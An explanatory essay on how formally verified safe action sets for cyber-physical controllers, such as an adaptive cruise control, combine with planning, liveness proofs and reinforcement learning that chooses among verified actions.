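# From verified safe actions to useful ones: how learning can choose within a safe set

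## What a safety proof settles and what it leaves undecided

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. An engineer models both the control software and the physics it acts on, states the property in a formal language, and constructs a proof that every behaviour the model allows has that property. A computer then checks the proof. If the model is right, a proof about a cruise control covers trips of any length, not just the one sequence of events in a test drive. Controllers that researchers have verified this way include those for adaptive cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance, the European Train Control System and quadcopters (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019, *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*).

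Most of this work concerns safety properties, which require that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. Planning, by contrast, means choosing actions to achieve an objective, such as arriving soon or burning little fuel. A useful controller needs both safety and planning, but a safety proof usually provides only safety.

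### Policies, rewards and the Markov decision process

The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions U, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the decision-maker observes the state s and takes an action u. P(s′ | s, u) is then the probability that the next state is s′, and R(s, u) is a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy is one that makes the expected value of

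R(s₀, u₀) + γR(s₁, u₁) + γ²R(s₂, u₂) + …

as large as possible. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for such a policy by trial and error, using the rewards that past actions brought.

This definition does not forbid any state. A crash is just a state with a low reward, and a policy may risk it if the expected gain is large enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a set of forbidden states, called the failure set, and requires that the probability of ever entering it be zero. The optimal policy is then the one with the highest expected reward among those that meet this requirement.

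### A car that must not hit the one in front

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, study an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. Two numbers make up the state: the gap r between the cars and their relative velocity v, which is negative while the gap shrinks. The safety property is r ≥ 0 at all times. The following car sets the relative acceleration and chooses again after a period of at most T. It has three options:

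- open the gap at rate A, which it may always do;
- close the gap at rate B, provided that r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A);
- keep the relative velocity as it is, provided that v = 0.

The left side of the inequality is the gap that will remain after closing for a full period T. By then the relative velocity will be v − BT, and if that is negative, the right side is the distance the follower will need to bring it back to zero. So the follower may close the gap for one more period only if it will still have room to recover afterwards. (The formula as printed in 2018 lacks the instruction that resets the clock at the start of each period. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, include the reset in their version of the model.)

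With A = 4, B = 2, T = 1 and v = −2, the gap after one period of closing is r − 3, the relative velocity is −4, and the recovery distance is 16/8 = 2. The follower may therefore close the gap when r is at least 5.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

If the gap is 4 instead, closing for one period leaves a gap of 1. The cars have not touched, so a check of only the next state would pass the action. But the follower is now approaching the leader at a speed of 4 and needs a distance of 2 to stop closing the gap, so it hits the leader about 0.3 time units later even if it brakes as hard as it can. An action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

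Looking a fixed number of steps further ahead does not solve the problem. With a gap of 199 and a relative velocity of −40, the follower will collide even under the hardest braking, but only after 9.3 periods, so a nine-period lookahead would not detect the collision. Any other fixed lookahead fails in the same way if the approach is fast enough.

What the check needs is a set of states that the system can stay in for ever. Control theorists call a set controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside it indefinitely. If such a set also contains no failure states, then a system that starts inside it need never fail. The union of two such sets is again such a set, because in each state the controller can follow whichever choice worked for the set that the state came from. There is therefore a largest one, which Oh and colleagues write as Ω*. The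 safe action set in a state s of Ω* is then

U_safe(s) = { u in U : every s′ with P(s′ | s, u) > 0 lies in Ω* }.

An action belongs to the set only if every state it could lead to, however improbable, is in Ω*. For continuous states, the condition applies to the support of the distribution over next states. A policy that starts in Ω* and always picks from this set never fails, and Oh and colleagues prove that no larger class of policies has that guarantee.

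For the cruise control, while the cars are approaching each other, Ω* is the set of states with r ≥ v²/(2A). At v = −2, the gap must be at least 0.5. Between 0.5 and 5, the follower is safe, but its only safe option is to open the gap. This dependence on speed is typical. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute the largest safe set for a small vehicle on a race track and find that it shrinks inwards from the track boundary as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more distance to stop or turn away.

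A verification method may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes the safe actions from the provably safe ones, here called the verified set. The cruise control model has a mild form of this error. Its starting condition is r ≥ v²/(2A) whether the cars are approaching or separating. With A = 4, two cars separating at 20 need a gap of 50 to meet the condition, so the model excludes them when they are 10 apart, even though they are in no danger.

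### How to find the set

If there are finitely many states, a simple deletion procedure finds Ω*. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) presents it as the solution of a game in which the environment is an opponent who picks the worst possible outcome. The procedure starts with all the states that are not failures. In each round, it deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states are Ω*, and the safe actions are those that keep the system inside it. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the same computation from the opponent's side, where the states excluded by round i are exactly those from which the opponent can force a failure within i steps. The computation is fast relative to the size of the model, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a running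 time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

The cruise control shows the procedure at work, and also where it breaks down. Let each period last exactly one time unit.

| Round | A state it deletes | Why no action saves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gap 1, velocity −4 | opening and closing both end in a collision within the period |
| 2 | gap 7, velocity −8 | closing collides at once; opening leads to gap 1, velocity −4 |
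| 3 | gap 17, velocity −12 | opening leads to gap 7, velocity −8; closing leads to gap 4, velocity −14, which went in round 1 |

The table could continue forever because the model puts no limit on speed. Round ten deletes the state with gap 199 and velocity −40, and every later round deletes a state with a faster approach.

A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start, that each pass through the control loop preserves, and that implies the safety property. Proving these three facts establishes safety for any number of passes. Fulton and Platzer point out that any proof of a formula like theirs proceeds by identifying a loop invariant. Here the invariant is again r ≥ v²/(2A).

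The proof uses the quantity m = r − v²/(2A), which changes at the rate v(1 − a/A), where a is the relative acceleration. When the follower opens the gap, a = A, so the rate is zero and m stays constant. It also stays constant when the follower holds a relative velocity of zero. When the follower closes the gap, a = −B and the rate is v(1 + B/A), so m rises while v is positive and falls once v is negative. Over a period of closing, m is therefore lowest at either the beginning or the end. It is at least zero at the beginning because the invariant held there, and at least zero at the end because the inequality in the model requires it. So m never drops below zero, and since v²/(2A) is never negative, neither does r. This proof covers infinitely many states and trips of any duration.

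Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automate the search for systems that mix software with continuous motion. Their first example is a train at position p that must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B. The engineer supplies the physics and the two actions but leaves the conditions blank, and the algorithm fills them in. The invariant comes out as e − p > v²/(2B), the braking distance. Braking needs no condition, while accelerating requires

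e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B),

which is the distance covered in one period of acceleration plus the braking distance from the new speed. It is the cruise control's inequality in other clothes.

Where no neat formula exists, engineers can compute the set numerically. Let l(s) measure how far a state is from failure, with negative values inside the failure set. Wang and colleagues give the equation

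V(s) = min { l(s), max over u of V(s′) }

for a system in which each action has a single successor s′. V(s) is the closest approach to failure that the best possible control can guarantee from s, and Ω* is the set of states where V is at least zero. For two approaching cars with l = r, the value under continuous control is the quantity m from the proof: 9.5 at a gap of 10 and 3.5 at a gap of 4, both with v = −2. The numerical method works on a grid over the state space, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

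### What remains undecided

At a gap of 4 and v = −2, opening the gap is the only verified action, so the proof determines what the car does. At a gap of 10 and the same v, the proof does not determine the action. Opening for one period leads to a gap of 10 with the cars separating at 2. Closing leads to a gap of 7 with the cars approaching at 4, where the recovery distance is 2. Both outcomes lie well inside Ω*, and the proof does not rank them.

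A controller that always opens the gap satisfies the theorem. Starting from a gap of 10, it has fallen 190 behind after ten periods, and the gap is then growing by 38 per unit of time. Fulton and Platzer call such a controller "safe but inefficient", and it is useless as a cruise control because it does not follow the car ahead.

The definition of the safe action set uses the list of possible successors and the failure set. It uses the probabilities in P only to tell possible outcomes from impossible ones, and it does not use the reward R or the discount factor γ. The safe action set would therefore stay the same if the passengers wanted to fall behind instead of keep up. A more permissive safety proof would not help with choosing among the safe actions, because it would add actions to the verified set and leave more to choose between.

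Fulton and Platzer explain that a verified controller is typically nondeterministic, meaning that it permits several actions in a state without choosing between them. Verification establishes that these actions are safe, but Fulton and Platzer write that verification results "do not solve the optimization problem without significant extra effort". Fulton and colleagues likewise say that safety constraints are necessary but not sufficient for adequate control. Their example is the Atari game Road Runner, where the safety model includes the car and the coyote that the bird must avoid, but not the seed it picks up, on which the score depends.

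The people who write the proofs deliberately leave the choice among safe actions to something else. Kabra and colleagues call a nondeterministic controller of this kind a control envelope, and it is useful because one proof covers many controllers built for different objectives. A railway can tune its trains for fuel economy this year and punctuality the next without proving anything again, as long as the new software stays inside the envelope.

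There are three views on how to make a system useful as well as safe. The first is to prove both that it stays safe and that it reaches its goal, which takes more work. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) derives controllers for both kinds of requirement within a single framework. The second is to let a reinforcement learning algorithm choose among the verified actions. Fulton and Platzer (2019) take this view in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* and consider such algorithms well suited to the task. The third is to give up the separate verified set and make safety part of what the system learns, through penalties in the reward or a limit on the expected harm from failures.

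## The view that reaching the goal should be proved too

Anyone who has proved a controller safe already has a model of how the system moves. If they can also state the goal precisely, they can use the same model to work out how to reach it, and the controller has nothing left to learn by trial and error.

In the cruise control example, suppose A = 4, B = 2 and each period lasts exactly one time unit. The cars start 20 apart at the same speed, and the goal is for the follower to match the leader's speed with a gap of between 5 and 10. The safety proof allows the follower to keep its relative velocity at zero for ever, which never reaches the goal. But the follower can also reach the goal safely. Two periods of closing and one of opening reduce the gap to 14 and return the cars to equal speed, and repeating those three steps reduces it to 8. Every step passes the safety conditions, and the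 plan can be found from the model without driving the car.

A proof that a plan reaches the goal has the same advantage over test drives as a safety proof. The calculation also shows in advance which states the goal can't be reached from, while a learner might find this out by getting stuck in them. Missing the goal can itself be the hazard, as when a robot's battery runs flat before it gets to the charging station. On this view, leaving the goal to a learning algorithm gives up a guarantee that the model could have provided.

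"The goal is reached" is a different kind of statement from "no crash occurs", and the features that make safety proofs convenient do not carry over to it.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions of safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into P. For example, once the cars have collided, nothing that happens later makes the trip collision-free. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an execution in P. No finite delay violates "the follower eventually reaches the goal", because the follower might still reach it later.

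Most practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "touch nothing until you have reached the shoulder, and do reach it" splits into "touch nothing before reaching the shoulder" and "eventually reach the shoulder".

The two parts need different proofs. The invariant that proves the cruise control safe doesn't prove that the follower reaches the goal, because it also holds if the follower stays at a gap of 20 for ever. A liveness proof needs what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that falls as the system runs but cannot fall for ever. For the plan above, this can be the number of periods left, which starts at six, drops by one each period and cannot go below zero.

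A goal with a deadline, such as "reach the goal within six periods", is a safety property, because any violation is plain once the sixth period ends. An engineer can add the number of remaining periods to the state and then use the same methods as for any other safety property. At a gap of 20 and equal speeds, the follower may hold for one period if seven remain but not if six remain, because the shortest plan takes six. This makes the model larger, with a copy of every state for every value of the clock, and someone has to pick the deadline. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use a related technique for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Their method stores the last k positions, where k is the order of the highest derivative, and solves an ordinary safety game over these histories. An engineer can therefore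 state some of what passengers want, such as a smooth ride, as safety, but an open-ended goal does not reduce to safety in this way.

### Waiting and going

A safety proof can cover many controllers because a single list of permitted actions captures every safe way of behaving. Cano and colleagues define a strategy as assigning a set of permitted actions to every history. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and every path it allows meets the requirement. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it allows every path that any winning strategy allows.

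For safety, the union of all winning strategies gives the safe action set. In each state, this set contains every action that some winning strategy from that state would take. Any such action leads only to states that also have a winning strategy, so a controller can choose freely from the set and never fail. The set also allows every safe strategy.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) states the theorem for games on finite graphs, in which a controller and its environment move a token along the edges. The winning region is the set of positions from which the controller can guarantee safety, and S is the set of the controller's edges that lead out of that region. The rule "never take an edge in S" is winning and maximally permissive. An algorithm finds S in time proportional to the number of edges.

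The next example replaces safety with a goal. A robot at a starting point has two actions. "Wait" leaves it where it is, and "go" takes it to the goal. The robot succeeds if it waits any finite number of times and then goes. A list that combines all these successful strategies must permit both actions at the starting point, so it also permits the robot to wait forever and never reach the goal.

Removing "wait" from the list makes it winning again, but excludes every strategy except going at once. A rule with memory could permit up to a thousand waits, but it would exclude the strategy that waits 1,001 times, which also succeeds. Whatever limit the designer chooses, a more permissive winning strategy exists, so none is maximally permissive.

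Alpern and Schneider's topological description of the two kinds of property shows why. In it, two executions are close if they agree for a long time before they differ, and safety properties are the closed sets, meaning those that contain all their limits. As n grows, "wait n times, then go" approaches "wait for ever". A list of permitted actions amounts to a safety property, because taking a forbidden action violates it at once. So any list, however long or clever, that allows all the finite waits also allows waiting for ever.

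### After every run, or after some run

Differential dynamic logic, the language in which Fulton and Platzer state their cruise control theorem, has a separate symbol for each kind of claim. If α is a program that describes the controller and the physics, then

[α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run.

The notation α* means "repeat α any number of times". The safety theorem has the form [α*](r ≥ 0), under the starting conditions, and the claim that a goal can be reached has the form ⟨α*⟩goal. For the robot, ⟨(wait or go)*⟩goal is true because one run consists of going, but [(wait or go)*]goal is false because the robot may wait every time.

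A proof of the first kind covers every controller inside a control envelope, but a proof of the second kind shows only that some sequence of choices reaches the goal. If an engineer replaces one controller in the envelope with another, the second proof doesn't guarantee that the new one will reach the goal.

A useful intermediate claim is [α*]⟨α*⟩goal, which means that whatever the controller has done so far, some continuation still reaches the goal. This rules out dead ends, such as a one-way street that leads away from the destination, but not endless delay, because the waiting robot can still reach the goal at every moment.

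The second modality is also too permissive when other agents are involved, because it can be satisfied by a run in which a neighbouring driver happens to make room. The engineer wants a choice for the controller that works whatever the neighbour does. That requires a game in which the controller's choices and the neighbour's belong to different players. Hybrid games, on which Kabra and colleagues based their 2025 framework, make this separation.

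### Working backwards from the goal

Reach-avoid analysis computes the states from which a controller can force the system into a target set without touching a failure state on the way. With finitely many states, it builds this set by adding states, whereas the procedure for safety deletes them. The analysis starts with the target states that are not failures. In each round it adds every non-failure state that has an action certain to lead into the set built so far. The set is complete when a round adds nothing.

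In the cruise control example, a gap of 8 at equal speed is in the target. A gap of 10 with the cars approaching at 4 joins in round one, because opening leads to the target. A gap of 13 with an approach speed of 2 joins in round two, a gap of 14 at equal speed in round three, and the starting state in round six. The round number is the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs. A controller that always picks an action leading to a lower round reaches the target in at most as many periods as the round number of the state it starts from.

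For continuous states there is a counterpart to the safety equation of the previous section. Let l(s) again be negative in the failure set, and let g(s) be at least zero exactly in the target. Then

V(s) = min { l(s), max { g(s), max over u of V(s′) } },

and the controller can force success where V is at least zero. But this equation has a trap in it. Suppose that in some state, with l = 5 and g = −1, the only action is to wait. The equation becomes V = min{5, max{−1, V}}, and every number from −1 to 5 solves it. A value of 3 would promise that the system reaches the target, which it never does. The right answer is the smallest solution, which the computation finds by starting from min{l, g} and working upwards. For safety the right answer is the largest solution. This is the wait-or-go problem again, in numerical form.

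Reach-avoid analysis needs the dynamics, bounds on any disturbances, and the target. On a grid, the computation grows exponentially, as it does for the largest safe set. The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, so if the follower should also stay at the chosen distance, the engineer must pick a target set that it can remain in.

### Going downhill without hitting the wall

Control engineers have a method that takes less computation and needs no grid. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and in every state other than the goal some control makes it fall. A control barrier function h is at least zero on a safe set, and the controller must keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh for some positive constant α. This lets h fall quickly far from the set's boundary but prevents it from falling at the boundary. At each instant the controller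 solves a small optimisation problem to find a control that satisfies the barrier condition and, as far as that condition allows, also makes V fall.

Each function can be correct and the combination can still fail. Suppose a robot in the plane chooses its velocity, the goal is at (0, 0), and V is the robot's squared distance from the goal. A wall fills the region with x between 2 and 3 and y between −2 and 2. The robot starts at (6, 1), and its desired velocity is (−x, −y), straight at the goal. In front of the wall, h = x − 3, so the barrier condition requires a horizontal velocity of at least −α(x − 3). If the controller always takes the permitted velocity closest to the desired one, y shrinks towards 0 while x shrinks towards 3, and the robot comes to rest against the wall at (3, 0).

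At that point only a move to the left would reduce V, and the barrier condition forbids it. The robot stays there for ever, safe but three units from its goal, although it could have driven round the wall. Control engineers call this state a deadlock, and every robot that starts directly in front of the wall converges to it. The risk of getting stuck depends heavily on the obstacle's shape. If a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) replaces the wall, only a robot heading exactly for the disc's centre gets stuck, and a small nudge frees it.

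This happens because both conditions constrain only the immediate rate of change, while getting around the wall requires moving away from the goal for a while. A function that decreased along the detour would solve the problem, but to find one, the engineer must know which detours exist, and that is most of the reach-avoid problem the method was supposed to avoid. So the method needs the equations of motion and two compatible functions, and proving separately that each function is valid does not prove that they are compatible.

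### Rules about what must happen again and again

If a list of permitted actions is too weak to express progress, one can use a richer description. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck represent a set of winning strategies by a strategy template, which places three kinds of condition on the controller's edges. The controller must never take an unsafe edge, and it may take a co-live edge only finitely often. The third condition concerns live groups, which are sets of edges. If the controller is infinitely often at a position where an edge of a live group begins, it must take some edge of that group infinitely often. For the waiting robot, a live group containing only "go" is enough, because it lets the robot wait at the starting point any finite number of times but not for ever.

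When the system must visit a goal again and again, the algorithm works backwards from the goal, much like reach-avoid analysis. It starts with the goal positions and adds every position from which all paths lead to them. Next it finds the controller's positions that have an edge into this set, makes those edges a live group, adds the positions to the set and repeats. The running time is proportional to the number of positions times the number of edges, and computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than computing a single winning strategy.

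These templates still miss some winning strategies. In Anand and colleagues' example there are three positions, a, b and d, and the token must visit d infinitely often. The controller can move from a to b or d, and from d back to a. At b the environment moves the token to a or d. The template requires the controller to keep using the edge from a to d. Another controller could move to b whenever the token has come to a from d, and move to d if the environment sends the token back to a. This strategy always gets the token to d. But if the environment moves from b to d every time, the controller never uses the edge from a to d, so it breaks the template while achieving the goal. Anand and colleagues mention an earlier kind of template, by Baier and co-workers, that captures every winning strategy. It is more complicated, takes more computation, and loses more when engineers combine several goals.

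Combining goals is hard because they can conflict. In Alpern and Schneider's paper, "end up in state a for ever" and "end up in state b for ever" are both liveness properties, but no execution satisfies both. Templates for two goals can conflict in the same way, for instance when one makes an edge co-live and the other needs it. Anand and colleagues' algorithm then requires the controller to eventually stop visiting the positions where the conflict arises, and recomputes. This can overlook solutions, though it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games they tried. Their method handles parity objectives, a general form that covers requirements such as "whenever a request arrives, answer it eventually". If an actuator fails and an edge disappears, the controller can often switch to another strategy in the template without solving the game again.

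### Enforcing progress while the system runs

A live group is awkward to enforce, because no finite stretch of behaviour violates it. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) solve this with counters. They place a shield between the system and a finished policy that gives each action a probability. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For each live group, it counts how often the system has been at one of the group's starting positions since it last took an action from the group. It then adds η × this count to the probability of the group's actions, where η is a tunable enforcement parameter, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Actions whose probability ends up at or below a threshold θ have it set to zero. Co-live actions lose probability each time the system takes them.

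Suppose the robot's policy waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, and the threshold θ is 0.05. With η = 0.1, the probability of going rises to 0.55 after ten waits in a row. After 170 waits, the probability of waiting has fallen to θ, so the robot must go. With η = 1, the robot reaches these two points after 1 and 17 waits. An operator can raise η while the system runs, for example when the battery is low.

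The shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities or the rewards, but the designer must decide how to treat chance. For example, an action might reach the goal half the time and otherwise leave the robot where it was. If the designer treats chance as an opponent, the robot may fail forever, so reaching the goal can't be guaranteed. If the outcomes are treated as random, the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1, and the chance of 20 failures in a row is below one in a million. Anand and colleagues support both treatments.

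They also prove that if the goal is achievable from every state, then for any tolerance ε there are settings of η and θ for which the shielded policy's discounted reward falls short of the original policy's by less than ε. A similar result holds for average reward when the controller can get from any state in the winning region to any other. The discounted result is less reassuring than it sounds. Its proof relies on a discounted sum depending almost entirely on the early steps, which a small η leaves nearly unchanged. If going lowers the reward, the shield keeps the discounted total high by letting the robot put off going until the loss hardly counts. The robot is still guaranteed to go eventually, but with no useful bound on when.

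Proving liveness also requires a model that doesn't overstate what the system can do. A model that allows too many outcomes only makes a safety proof more cautious, but it can make a liveness proof wrong, because the proof may rely on a path that doesn't exist in the world. Anand and colleagues write that working without access to the exact transition structure would require abstractions that overestimate the possible behaviour for safety and underestimate it for liveness, which they leave to future work.

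### Rules for pulling over

In automated driving, for example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules from which engineers can prove that a car causes no collision. Each rule pairs a condition on the present situation with a proper response, such as braking when the gap to the car in front is about to become too small. The rules don't cover where the car is going. Suppose the car needs to make an emergency stop at a marked place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If it only avoids collisions, it may never find an opening to change lanes and may drive past the place.

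Goal-Aware RSS adds the goal to the rules. Its logic uses statements of the form [P] α [Q] : S. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), this means that if the response α starts when P is true, then α terminates, Q is true at the end, and S is true throughout. S is freedom from collisions and Q is the goal. Because α must terminate, a response that leaves the car waiting forever does not satisfy the statement.

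Engineers derive the condition P by working backwards from the goal. As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes, they split the scenario into stages and give each a subgoal, such as "be in lane 2". Each stage's precondition must guarantee that the car reaches the subgoal safely and that the next stage's precondition then holds. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If each lane change takes three seconds, the car covers 60 metres during it. A car that keeps its speed until it is on the shoulder must therefore begin the last lane change at least 110 metres before the stopping place, and the first at least 170 metres before it. Other traffic adds further conditions. To merge in front of another vehicle, the car may have to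 accelerate, and it may then be going too fast to stop in time.

In simulated tests of the pull-over scenario, a supervisor using the goal-aware rule brought the car safely to its stopping place, while one using only the collision-avoidance rule failed to get it there. As the wait-or-go example suggests, the goal-aware rule has a drawback. The response α is a deterministic program, so the theorem covers only one way of driving, whereas a safety envelope covers many. Engineers must also derive a separate rule for each scenario, which requires detailed knowledge of the lanes, the stopping place, and the limits on what the other vehicles may do.

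### Several routes that all succeed

Even a complete proof of success can leave the controller with a choice. In the pull-over scenario, the car may merge between two vehicles or behind both. Each manoeuvre has its own precondition, and when both preconditions hold, the proofs give no reason to choose one over the other.

The cruise control has the same problem. The follower can also get from a gap of 20 to a gap of 8 at equal speed by closing for three periods, opening for two and closing for one. This plan takes six periods, as long as the plan at the start of this section, and also passes every safety check. However, the cars approach each other at up to 6 instead of 4, a difference that a passenger might well care about and that the stated goal does not cover. Adding a limit on approach speed would exclude the rougher plan, but a designer who keeps adding limits until one plan remains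 is in effect optimising by hand.

Full planning can find the best policy within the safe action set without trial and error, provided the designer knows the transition probabilities and can write down a reward that reflects comfort, fuel and time. Dynamic programming does this by computing expected rewards backwards from later steps to earlier ones. But the designer then has to know much more. Guaranteeing arrival already requires a target and a model whose routes to it really exist, and finding the best policy also requires the probabilities and the reward.

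Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, encounter this limit in games where both players move simultaneously. In one example, a robot has to enter a green area without another robot, and each chooses between moving clockwise and anticlockwise. The other robot can foil any fixed choice, so the first must randomise, and it then succeeds with probability 1. The template requires positive probabilities for certain moves but leaves their exact values open. The values that succeed soonest depend on the other robot's habits, which nobody knows in advance. In a proof-of-concept experiment, the first robot estimated those habits from observed moves and adjusted its probabilities within the template.

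## The view that learning should choose within the verified set

The robot in that experiment got its guarantee from a template and learned its exact probabilities from experience. Two groups independently turned this approach into a general method, in which engineers prove in advance which actions are safe and a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses among them. Fulton and Platzer developed it for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) did so for finite models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

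### What the proof needs and what the learner can find out

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. While its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. These figures are enough to prove a controller safe but not to minimise the heater's energy use, which depends on the water level, though nobody knows exactly how. A learner can find out by keeping the tank at different levels and recording the energy used.

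Sometimes the missing information is about people's preferences. The designer of a self-driving car can write down rules about lanes, red lights and speed limits before the car is sold, but how a particular passenger weighs an early arrival against a smooth ride only becomes clear once they use the car.

Even where engineers have a model, it may list the possible outcomes without their probabilities, which is enough to ensure safety but too coarse for good performance. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems), Fulton and Platzer describe a car whose acceleration is subject to a disturbance between two known bounds. Their proof covers every value between the bounds, including unlikely ones, which matter over time. If a dangerous disturbance has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in each period, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding one for 100 periods is only 0.6 per cent.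 Bounds are usually much easier to establish than a full distribution, but a car that always planned for the worst disturbance would drive very cautiously. A learner can adjust to how often disturbances actually occur, while the proof covers the rare ones.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that must deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. It models the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. This is an inaccurate description of air traffic, but the safety proof still holds, because a drone that can evade a deliberate attacker can also evade a careless drone. The model can also leave out the temperature and the delivery address, since neither affects whether the drone hits something. With 100 possible positions and 100 possible addresses, leaving out the address cuts 10,000 combinations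 to 100. The same verified set then also works for every address.

Kabra and colleagues make a similar point about industrial controllers, many of which are too complex to verify directly. A control envelope only has to model the parts of the controller that matter for safety. They name learning agents as one application of control envelopes.

Nothing here guarantees that the learner ever reaches the goal, and anyone who thinks the goal should be proved too will object to that. Koenighofer and colleagues partly answer this objection. The safety filter can block any action that would put the goal out of reach, and a learner that sometimes explores at random will eventually try every action the filter permits. If the robot that can wait or go picks at random between the two actions a tenth of the time, it goes with a probability of at least 5 per cent at each step, and the chance that it is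 still waiting after 60 steps is below 5 per cent. This works only while the learner keeps exploring. Designers often switch exploration off after training, and reaching the goal then depends on what the learner has learned.

### A fallback controller that gets in the way

A simpler way to combine a verified controller with an unverified one is to let the verified one take over in emergencies. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built such a system in 2019. Its verified fallback controller took over from the primary controller whenever a vehicle reached a critical state and had to act at once to avoid a collision.

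*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then recognised that this arrangement could hurt the mission, because the two controllers might interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives no flight or simulation in which it happened.

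The robot that came to rest against the wall was stuck between its desired velocity and the barrier condition. A learner that trains with the restriction in place is better placed to avoid this, because it gets no reward for driving at the wall and, if it explores enough, can discover that driving round the wall earns more.

The laboratory responded differently, with a project called Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning. The team trained a neural network to avoid other aircraft while straying as little as possible from its goal, and then tried to verify the network itself. They used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. If no permitted input leads to an unsafe output, the network is safe. Kouskoulas and colleagues write that such guarantees are in general too difficult to obtain over a continuous range of inputs,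 and the project worked with small networks. The laboratory's experience therefore supports the complaint about fallback controllers, but it is not evidence that learning within a verified set solves the problem.

### Justified speculative control, line by line

Fulton and Platzer call their algorithm justified speculative control. "Speculative" refers to what the learner may do once the model turns out to be wrong. While the model holds, the algorithm is an ordinary reinforcement learning loop with two added checks.

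The controller monitor takes a state and an action and returns true if the verified controller could have chosen that action in that state. The model monitor takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and returns true if the model, including its physics, allows that step. A tool called ModelPlex derives both monitors from the verified model and proves them correct. Each monitor is a formula in ordinary arithmetic that a computer can evaluate while the system runs.

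The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Lines 2 and 3 set the previous state and the current state to the starting state, and the last action to "do nothing". The model monitor always accepts this combination.
2. Line 4 repeats everything below until the system reaches a terminal state.
3. Line 5 asks the model monitor whether the model explains the step from the previous state to the current one.
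4. If it does, line 6 collects all the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state and lets the learner choose one of them. (Lines 7 and 8 cover the other case.)
5. Lines 9 and 10 record the current state as the previous one, carry out the action and observe the new state.
6. Line 11 lets the learner update whatever it has learned, using the old state, the action and the new state.

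(The listing as printed has a small slip. It never replaces "do nothing" with the action just taken, so from the second pass onwards line 5 would check the wrong action. The formal definition that Fulton and Platzer use for their theorem has the right one.)

In the cruise control example, let A = 4 and B = 2, with periods of exactly one time unit, a gap of 10 and a relative velocity of −2. The controller monitor accepts opening and closing the gap, but rejects holding because the relative velocity isn't zero. If the learner closes the gap, the model predicts a gap of 7 and a relative velocity of −4, and the model monitor returns true if the sensors agree. The controller monitor then rejects closing, because another period of it would leave a gap of 2 and the follower would need 4.5 to recover. The learner can only open the gap, which brings the cars to equal speed at a gap of 5, where all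 three actions are available.

What happens in line 11 depends on the learning algorithm. Fulton and Platzer use Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number Q(s, u) for every state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards

R(s, u) + γ × (the largest entry in the table for the next state s′).

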